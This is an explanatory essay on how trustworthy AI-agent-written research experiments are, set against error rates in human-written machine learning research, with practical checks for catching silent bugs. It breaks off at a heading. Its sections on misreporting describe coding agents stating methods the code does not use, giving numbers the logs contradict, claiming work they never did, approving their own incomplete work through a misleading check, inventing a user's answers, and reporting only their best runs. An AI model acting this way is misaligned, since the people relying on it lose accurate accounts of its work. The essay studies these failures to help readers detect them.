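Paul Sutter is an astrophysicist, so the same gap in knowledge can't explain what happened to him. In February 2026, he gave a talk to collaborators about a new version of his algorithm for finding cosmic voids, the empty regions between galaxies (Tangermann, 2026, *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*). He had written the update with a lot of help from an AI. The new version was ten times faster than the old one and could handle sky surveys a hundred times larger.

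Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said something seemed off. The new code was mishandling the edges of the surveys. In an essay that August, Sutter called the error "subtle" but "very wrong", and said everything that depended on it was wrong too.

Sutter knew the subject and had worked on the algorithm for years, yet he had prepared a whole talk without noticing the problem. Automation bias may be one reason. Another may be that the new version really was faster, which gave him little cause to look for faults. Even if the new results had differed from the old ones, he might not have been alarmed, because he had designed the update to handle messy data better and would have expected some differences.

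The collaborator, by contrast, had the relevant knowledge and had not spent long sessions building the code with an AI. Only 10 of the 506 accounts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey mentioned that kind of help. This is a single case, and it is known only because the collaborator caught the error, so it can't show how often colleagues would catch such errors.

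## When the written report does not match the code

When a coding agent finishes an experiment, it leaves behind scripts, result files and logs (the records a program writes while it runs), and gives the user a short summary of what it did and found. Someone who can't read the code relies on that summary most. The agent may also draft the published write-up, as Claude Code did for the Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty experiment. That article's list of limitations left out a data problem that affected 68% of the runs.

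A wrong summary can make a conclusion false even when the code has no bugs. The invented values used earlier gave a 21% chance that at least one conclusion-changing bug survives. If there is also an independent 10% chance that the report misstates the main result, the chance of at least one of these problems is about 29% (1 − 0.79 × 0.90).

### Four kinds of misreporting

Suppose an agent has tested whether a safety instruction makes a model refuse more harmful requests. The agent might claim work it didn't do, such as checking 50 scores by hand. It might describe a method that differs from the code, such as grading by a language model when the script only searched for "I'm sorry". It might give a number that contradicts the logs, perhaps a refusal rate from an earlier trial run. Or it might overstate the conclusion by writing that safety instructions make reasoning models safer when it tested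 only one instruction on one model.

A report can stop matching the code without any intent to deceive. If an agent changes the scorer after drafting the method description, the description becomes false unless someone updates it. This can happen many times in a long session with many reruns.

### Nine agents, 135 papers and 114 failures

The most detailed evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 resulting projects covered fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and scientific machine learning, and an agent could carry them all out in code.

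Nine agents attempted every project. Each received the original paper with its code and data, plus a detailed specification, and had no time limit. Each agent had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs.

Lee and colleagues assessed integrity with a checklist for each project, averaging about 18 items, such as whether the reported numbers could be traced to the logs and whether the code implemented the method in the paper. Claude Opus 5 drafted the checklists and the scientists edited them. The specification described these requirements to the agents in advance. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could open the files, then judged each submission four times. An item passed if at least three of the four judgements passed it, and a paper passed only if every item did.

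Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. The 21 that passed came from three agents:

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers that passed every item | Papers that passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 54–67% each | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The six agents with no passing paper were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. No agent produced a paper that both passed and met all the scientific requirements.

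All four kinds of misreporting appeared, and many papers had several:

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Description of the method doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent didn't do | 68 |
| Agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 |
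| Results typed into the code but presented as computed | 2 |

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the judge's verdicts and give examples of the discrepancies it flagged. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 passes through the data when the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten repetitions after running nine. A third described a term in a physical model that its final simulation never applied. In each case the agent's paper was close to what the agent had done, which makes the error hard to suspect.

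### Agents that approved their own work

Whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues' software restarted it and prompted it to assess its own submission, until the agent judged the work complete or had been restarted five times. By the strict standard, only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the specification required.

Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs to find out why. In 58, the agent checked its work too leniently, either by treating a narrow check as proof that the whole task was done or by accepting results despite evidence against them. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

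An agent can write a check that looks convincing but misses the agent's own mistake. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its script scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the runs had finished, and gave that program the script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A user who saw "41/41" would have had no reason to look further. Finding the gap required comparing the list with the plan, which takes patience but little programming skill.

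### How much the strict rule and the AI judge matter

A paper must pass all 18 items, which is a harsh rule. An agent that got each item right 95% of the time, independently, would pass all 18 in only 40% of its papers (0.95¹⁸). A paper that reports ten repetitions when only nine were run fails, just like one that reports an invented experiment. The 114 failures are therefore papers with at least one integrity problem, and nobody has established how many of their main conclusions were false as a result.

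Relaxing the rule to require a paper to pass only 90% of the items raises the number of passing papers from 21 to 31, but the six weaker agents still have none.

The judge is a more serious concern, because the model used, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best score. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists, who each read three of the AI-written papers. The judge and the scientists agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had met its goal, and on 83% of the major weaknesses that the checklists covered. But the scientists were assessing papers, so their agreement with the judge is weak evidence of how well it compared those papers with thousands of lines of code and logs.

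Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions with the same checklists. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges disagreed about 8. Pass rates depend on the judge, but even if a more lenient judge doubled the number of passes across the whole benchmark, more than two thirds of the papers would still fail.

The ranking looks more reliable than the pass rates. Claude also found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then used a program without a language model to match reported numbers to the agents' result files. It confirmed the source of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. These percentages are minimums because the program misses many numbers that do have a source. The GPT-6 Astra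 figure is based on only four papers.

The choice of agent therefore matters a lot to someone who can't check the report. Newer models also did much better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 passed no papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed four. Models released since then may do better still.

These projects were far larger than a typical newcomer's experiment, and an agent has fewer details to get wrong in a short script. But there is evidence of the same problem in machine learning research. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks, though that was in 2025, with weaker models.

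Agents can also produce a large body of work without obvious failures. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work for weeks on optimisation theory and physical science, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Much of that work was theoretical, and a computer had verified some of the proofs step by step. They estimate that checking everything the agents produced would take them months.

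### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the logs might be invented, or it might be a real result from something else. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numbers by hand in 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. Of 211 numbers presented as results, 158 came from the source the paper implied and 53 (25%) did not. The true share is probably higher, because the sample deliberately included many numbers the matching program had already confirmed.

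Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. After weighting to represent the papers as a whole, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, but the agent may not have invented them. It could have calculated a value without saving it, or quoted one from earlier research.

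Some of the mix-ups would change a reader's view of the result. One agent reported an accuracy measure of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure came from the ordinary method that the new one was supposed to beat. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A third wrote that its method multiplied the number of operations in a quantum program by 1.57, but the only matching entry in its files recorded that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

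A careful beginner is most likely to check a reported number by searching for it in the results folder, but a number can appear there without supporting the report's claim. Someone who searches for 0.9992 will find it and feel reassured. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this kind of search, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It is more useful to check which run produced the number, and for which model and condition. To do this, a non-expert can ask the agent to name the file and line, then read the label next to the value. Labels such as "baseline" or "std" (standard deviation) are often understandable without any programming knowledge.

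### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

People who direct an agent step by step might catch its false claims as they work. Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for such claims in 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of conversations with coding agents, and from Transluce's own internal use of such agents.

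Transluce defines overselling as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's evidence supports. An agent that reports passing tests it never ran is overselling, even if they would have passed, but an agent that admits it couldn't test something is not. Claude Opus 5 applied this definition to each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the opposite case for any session that Opus had marked as severe.

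Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. A false claim counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each one and saved them as the user's decisions. The user had never seen a question and asked where the answers had come from.

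In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. This is overselling, but it isn't severe because the user could look at the page. In a safety experiment, a beginner would find it much harder to check at a glance a statement like "I verified that the scorer handles refusals correctly."

Transluce's 1.8% rate is far below the 84% of papers that failed in *Into the Unknown*, but the two figures measure different things. Transluce counted only the worst cases in sessions of ordinary software work, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch in a complete research paper. A project also takes many sessions, and if each had an independent 1.8% chance of severe overselling, the chance of at least one case over 20 sessions would be about 30%.

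Differences between sources or models in Transluce's data are hard to interpret. The two sources contain different users and tasks, and each model was used in a different, non-random subset of sessions. A higher rate for one source or model could reflect harder tasks, longer sessions or vaguer requests, so a newcomer can't use these data to decide which agent to trust.

### Working code and poor research judgement

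A project can fail even if the code works and the report describes it honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One, by researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

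The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one fault in the software that ran them. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

They objected to the agents' judgement. In the persona project, the agent seemed to have picked the personality traits by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same points during the work, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

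Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more attractive. In five cases a sub-agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The results may differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate misrepresentation, while Lee and colleagues' checklist also penalised small discrepancies. The instruction to double-check may also have helped. Two papers are too few to decide between these explanations. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions, but the scores were so low that there is little doubt the papers were poor.

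*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Alfaqeeh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a problem that lies between misreporting and poor judgement. In this test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' records show that they knew what they were doing. Once Epoch removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained, so the write-ups had overstated the results.

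A report that gives only the best of many runs can mislead even when every number in it is real and comes from correct code. If a new method does nothing and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, which looks like a modest improvement. A newcomer who asks an agent to "try some variations and report what works" may be asking for this kind of report.

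These failures need different remedies. Checking code line by line would not have fixed either of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, and even a good research design can't make up for a scorer that counts empty replies as refusals.

### What a reader of the report alone can detect

Readers can often spot an overstated conclusion from the report alone, because the report contains both the claim and the evidence for it. Nguyen didn't need the agent's code to see that a few failed attempts can't prove something is impossible. Readers can also notice a missing comparison, a small sample or a test on only one model.

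Simple arithmetic exposes some wrong numbers. If a report gives a detection rate of 83% on 50 tasks, at least one of those numbers is wrong, because 41 successes would be 82% and 42 would be 84%. Psychologists have automated this kind of check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a tool called statcheck, which recalculates significance tests from the figures printed beside them and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined.

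But a consistent report can still be wrong. In the earlier example of empty replies, the report would give a refusal rate of 65% (130 of 200) with a correctly calculated p-value. A reader also cannot tell from the text whether the agent really checked 50 scores by hand, whether the script used the scorer the report describes, or whether the report left out 20 other runs.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automatically carry out machine learning research and write the paper. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a method that learned the true pattern should score about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers.

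Neither system had done so, but the code showed that both had sometimes used partial or invented datasets without reporting it. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71%, above the expected limit of about 70%, because it had tested its method on only part of the data. In another, it made up a dataset to speed up training, according to its logs, and reported a score of 66%, which would not have made a reader suspicious. Neither paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented datasets in five runs, and its papers sometimes left this out.

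Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could tell if projects contained one of several faults, such as reporting only the most favourable results. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The research systems and the model that checked their work date from 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but even a better model can't detect a fault from a paper that contains no trace of it.

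If a newcomer publishes the code, logs and raw replies with the write-up, other people can find these faults even if the newcomer can't. The published files have to be the ones that produced the reported results, because an agent asked to tidy a project before publication may rewrite the scripts or delete the failed runs.

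## How often human-written machine learning research fails, and whether others notice

Researchers who write their own code also publish false results, so an error rate for AI-written experiments means little without a human error rate to compare it with. The closest comparison is general machine learning research, because it uses the same kinds of data, models and scorers as safety experiments.

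### Data leakage in seventeen fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 papers in which scientists had documented mistakes in their field's use of machine learning, in fields including medicine, genomics and computer security. All 20 reported data leakage, and the errors affected 329 papers in total. Coding assistants were not yet common, so people had written nearly all of the code behind the affected papers.

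Reviewers found problems in 11 of 58 software engineering papers, 23 of 41 genomics papers and 30 of 30 computer security papers. Some of the leakage was blatant. One model predicted whether people had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. Researchers claimed that another model could predict gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test sets contained data from the same patients.

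Kapoor and Narayanan call 329 a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews covered the papers' text but not their code. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because the papers weren't a random sample and scientists may be more likely to review a field they already distrust.

### Four false findings about civil wars

To see whether such errors change conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code behind political science research that predicts where civil wars will break out. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models did this far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared their complete code and data.

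Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the same four that claimed complex models did better. Three of the errors involved imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates based on the rest of the data. One team had imputed its training and test data together. Suppose a country's economic growth is missing for one year in the test set. If the software estimates it from similar cases, and counts having a civil war as a similarity, the estimate will resemble growth in other countries at war. The model can then use that estimate to detect the war, although a real forecaster would not have had it. Two other teams wrongly reused an imputed dataset, and the fourth used variables that were stand-ins for civil war.

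When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers from top-ten political science journals, the advantage of the complex models disappeared in three of them. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers.

These errors invalidated the results without any visible sign, and they came from people who knew their subject but were applying methods from another field. Domain experts who move into AI safety are in a similar position. But with only 12 papers, an error rate of one in three is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 65%. Leakage inflates scores, which explains why the flawed papers were the ones with the exciting result.

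Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data, so its score of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

### Why a failed replication doesn't prove there was a bug

Most evidence on human-written research comes from failed attempts to reproduce published results. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 63.5% of these attempts succeeded. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond.

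*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* points out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. The gap may also mean that many papers left out details that only the authors could supply. In that case, a reproduction could fail even though the original code was correct. A reproduction can also fail because the person writing the new code makes a mistake. The agents in *RECLAIM* faced both problems when they worked only from a paper's description.

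A replication can also fail by chance. Suppose a safety measure lowers the rate of harmful replies from 12.5% to 7.5%. With 200 replies in each arm, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it must be almost 6 points to be statistically significant. A flawless replication of that size would miss the threshold about 60% of the time.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the code is right, because rerunning code with a bug gives the same wrong answer. For example, Fluri and colleagues reproduced the RLHF paper's original result even though most of each story was missing. We can't estimate a failure rate for safety research from one such case, and reruns aren't a random sample, because people tend to rerun papers that they want to build on or already doubt.

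People who have the original code and data also fairly often fail to fully reproduce a paper's results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) analyzes the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers try to reproduce published papers. In 10 of the 28 attempts where volunteers had all the code and data, they could confirm the paper only in part.

### Mistakes in recent AI papers

AI models have made it possible to check many more papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as an incorrect formula or a number that contradicts a table, and a second model removed false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

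Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of the checker's flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of those. If both figures apply to all the papers, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60).

Most of the mistakes were minor, but about 27% of the papers had at least one that the checker marked as potentially substantive, meaning that it might change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The conclusions of these papers aren't necessarily false. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of 0.3 million, which would mislead readers but needn't affect the experiment.

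The checker also read only the papers, so it couldn't have found a silent bug in the code. The code-scanning tool in *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) flagged at least one flaw, confirmed by another model, in the code of 24 of 32 scientific papers. Only 5 of the 85 confirmed flaws were in the most serious category, which includes leakage.

The average number of mistakes found in a NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the checker was given only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't explain the increase. Coding assistants spread over the same years, but competition and the pressure to publish also grew, with ICLR submissions rising from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

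Errors in human-made tests have also distorted what people believe about AI. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes how physicists rechecked six widely used physics benchmarks. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were physics errors by the model. The others were marked wrong because of incorrect answer keys, unclear questions or faulty graders. After experts repaired or removed the bad questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Rechecking the answers marked wrong may exaggerate the improvement, because it can't uncover wrong answers that the grader accepted. Still, the corrected scores suggest that models have nearly mastered these tests, whereas the old ones suggested that they struggled with advanced physics.

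### Agents rerun the papers of a whole conference

In July 2026 a US company used AI agents to check all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. A Chinese news article by Cheng (程, 2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the results. Ninety-two of the papers made at least five claims that the agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only 8.

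Cheng overstates the result by describing the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. Some had missing files or relied on software versions that no longer work together, and four depended on AI models that are no longer available. The agents may also have failed where a person would have succeeded. But they found some real contradictions. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained.

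| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan's civil war papers | An error overturned the main finding | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Raff's new implementations | New code didn't reproduce the result | 36.5% of 255 |
| 2022 Reproducibility Challenge, with code and data | Some main claims didn't hold up | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Bianchi and colleagues' checker | The text had a potentially substantive mistake | about 27% of 2,500 |
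| ICML 2026 oral papers | Agents reproduced at most 40% of the claims | 58 of 92 (63%) |

These rates measure different things, so it is largely coincidence that four of them are close together. Only the civil war papers give a rate of invalidating errors, and they are the smallest sample. These rates are also not comparable to Lee and colleagues' finding that 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed their integrity check, because that check counted any mismatch, however small.

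### What reviewers, commenters and released code can catch

Peer reviewers mostly judge a paper by reading it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that journals often don't require authors to share their code or data with reviewers, and that reviewers who do receive them rarely have time to rerun the work and look for errors. Reviewers can still object to a weak comparison or an exaggerated conclusion.

Reviewers also miss faults that take no programming skill to find. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, checked 4,841 papers and found at least 100 citations that an AI had apparently made up. Their company sells the tool they used, so they had an interest in finding problems, but anyone can check whether a citation exists. Reviewers who don't check citations are unlikely to notice a scorer that mishandles empty replies.

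Many newcomers publish safety experiments as forum posts, where comments take the place of peer review. A commenter may know the subject better than an assigned reviewer, but commenting is voluntary, and a post that attracts little interest may get no scrutiny. Like any reader, a commenter needs the code and the model's replies to find a silent bug.

In *Trust, but Clone the Repo*, an outsider checked a study published in *The Geographical Journal* in February 2026. The study, a computer analysis of Romanian news about four monuments, concluded that public discussion had become more negative and intense after 2022. The outsider downloaded the script and data, found only 61 articles, and argued that the makeup of this small collection had produced the trend. The original researchers had uploaded the files the day after publication, so the journal's reviewers can't have used that public copy.

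Some journals now encourage attempts to reproduce published results. For example, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* awards badges for sharing code and data and publishes reports by people who try to reproduce its papers, according to *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026).

Even when someone finds an error, others may never hear about it. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that mathematicians rarely correct published mistakes in public, and that the corrections survive as folklore among specialists. If the same is true in AI safety, newcomers don't know which published results experts have stopped believing, and an assistant that learned from the published papers may not know either.

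### Can AI audit the literature?

Kaurov and Oreskes predicted in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025) that a comprehensive AI audit would uncover some fraud and a much larger number of ordinary errors. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents have since begun finding decades-old errors.

AI models have improved quickly at spotting known errors. In an early test, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, no model scored above about 21% at finding mistakes that had led to a correction or retraction. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on errors in research that evaluates government policies. The best model found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% in July 2026. The 99% figure comes from the simplest version of the test, with one error at a time.

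Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had made the seven errors they all missed by deleting information from the paper rather than adding something false.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in an audit because even a low false alarm rate produces a long list of nonexistent errors when a checker examines thousands of sound claims. An astrophysics project ran into this problem in November 2026. Its website, run by Casey Handmer, listed 872 major errors that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in published papers. The announcement said the project had audited 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of those had only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions,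 which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to examine a few entries on papers Torrey knew. The first entry listed as an error a 2015 paper's claim that simulations agreed with observations, on the grounds that the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. The AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astrophysicists generally avoid because each one is uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he co-authored one of the studies that the site listed as criticising its claim.

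Durrett concludes that many of the 872 listed errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that experts had to spend time correcting them. But Torrey looked at only a few entries and didn't choose them at random, so nobody knows what share of the list is wrong, and hundreds of entries could still be real errors.

Mathematicians report better results. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers and confirmed that all five mistakes it flagged were real, including one in a proof Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. This may be partly because a proof is either valid or not, while astrophysicists have to judge how close a simulation must be to the observations before they can say it "matches".

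Checking papers before publication may also help. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. An AI search for counterexamples found major errors in 39 of 656 papers (5.95%) posted before August 2026 and in 2 of 137 (1.46%) posted in August and September. With so few errors in the later group, the size of the drop is uncertain.

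### When a newcomer asks an AI whether a result is sound

Castillo-Ramirez and Torrey could both tell whether an AI's objection was correct, but a newcomer often can't. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 200 newcomers' experiments contain a bug that invalidates the results, and an AI reviewer raises a serious objection to 90% of the faulty experiments and 30% of the sound ones. The reviewer would object to 45 faulty experiments and 45 sound ones, so each objection would have an even chance of being right. A newcomer who asks the assistant to fix every problem the reviewer raises would change working code half the time, and might introduce a bug by doing so.

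When this reviewer finds nothing wrong, the experiment is probably sound, because only 5 of the other 110 experiments are faulty (about 5%). But that rate applies only if the reviewer can see the evidence. If the newcomer gives it only a write-up that never mentions the 60 empty replies, the reviewer may miss the fault, just as every system in Litvak's test missed seven errors of omission. The newcomer should therefore give it the code and raw replies as well.

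Asking several models would catch more errors, as Litvak's pooled result suggests, but it would also produce more false alarms. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly object to 30% of sound experiments would together object to 66% of them.

Newcomers can settle some objections by asking for an example. If the AI says that the scorer counts empty replies as refusals, it should be able to point to a row where that happened, which the newcomer can then check in the file. An example wouldn't have settled the dispute over the 2015 astrophysics paper, because resolving it required someone who knew how the field uses its measurements.

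### What the human record excuses

Political scientists published invalid findings in leading journals, and physics benchmarks understated a model's score by about 30 points. Since experts make errors like these, it would be unfair to expect beginners' work to be perfect, or to dismiss an experiment just because a beginner made it with AI.

Even if AI-written experiments had the same error rate as human-written ones, they could be less safe to rely on. People who wrote their own code can usually answer questions about it, and Raff's attempts to reproduce papers succeeded far more often when the authors helped. A newcomer may be unable to explain code that an AI assistant wrote.

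AI also increases the number of experiments faster than the number of people who can check them. Suppose 10% of experiments give false results, whoever writes the code, and a research community can check 20 experiments a year. If it publishes 40 experiments a year, 20 go unchecked, and about 2 of those have false results. If AI assistants raise the number published to 400, then 380 go unchecked, and about 38 of those have false results. The community also gains many more true results, but readers have less help telling them from the false ones.

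Repeated findings may also become less convincing. Two researchers who each write their own scorer will probably make different mistakes, so agreement between their results is evidence that the finding is correct. That evidence is weaker when two newcomers use the same assistant, because their results may agree only because it gave them both the same faulty scorer.

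## Tests that expose silent bugs

People running an original experiment can test their code on made-up data with an obvious answer, or under conditions where no effect should appear. They need these checks because nobody knows the experiment's right result yet, so they can't compare the code's output against it. Most of these checks take little programming skill. No study appears to have measured how many invalidating bugs non-experts catch with them, so the evidence comes from other software and from individual research projects.

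The earlier refusal experiment shows what each check can find. It compared 200 replies generated with a long safety instruction to 200 generated without it. The scorer counted 60 empty replies from the group with the instruction as refusals, which created a false 15-point effect.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs the experiment's own code on a case whose correct result the researcher already knows. For the refusal experiment, the researcher could write 20 replies by hand: ten refusals in varied wording, six helpful answers and four empty replies. Before running the scorer, they write down that it should report ten refusals. The faulty scorer reports 14, so the researcher finds the bug without reading any code.

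Planting a known effect tests the rest of the program. The researcher asks the assistant to replace the model with 400 ready-made replies, 200 for each arm, with 120 refusals in the treated arm and 80 in the other. The final chart should show refusal rates of 60% and 40%, and a difference of 20 points. If the script swaps the arms, the difference will be −20, and if it divides by the wrong total, the percentages will be wrong. The researcher should also run a version with no planted effect, in case the script reports an improvement whatever the data.

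Tests with ready-made replies can't check whether the real model receives the right text. To check, the researcher can temporarily replace the safety instruction with one whose effect is obvious, such as "begin every reply with the word banana". If no reply begins that way, the instruction probably never reached the model. This test would have exposed the bug in the earlier script, which prepared a warning against flattery but didn't send it.

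Two experiments on ordinary software suggest that known-answer tests can rule out all but rare bugs. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 tests with known answers before running on a million new inputs, and all 27 were right on more than 99% of those inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The worst of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests failed on about 1% of inputs. A bug that rare will seldom matter in an experiment that averages hundreds of replies.

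However, those tests used the same kind of random inputs as the later runs, and a trusted reference program supplied the answers. A test with twenty handwritten replies catches only the bugs that those replies trigger, and a newcomer may not think to include an empty reply.

Researchers can also check that a measure distinguishes things that clearly differ. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted player. Before training, they measured the accuracy of several scripted players. A careful player hit 99.7% of its shots, one that fired too readily hit 31.9%, and one with a half-second delay hit nothing. A safety researcher could similarly test a measure of refusal on one model that refuses almost everything and another that refuses almost nothing.

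### Negative controls

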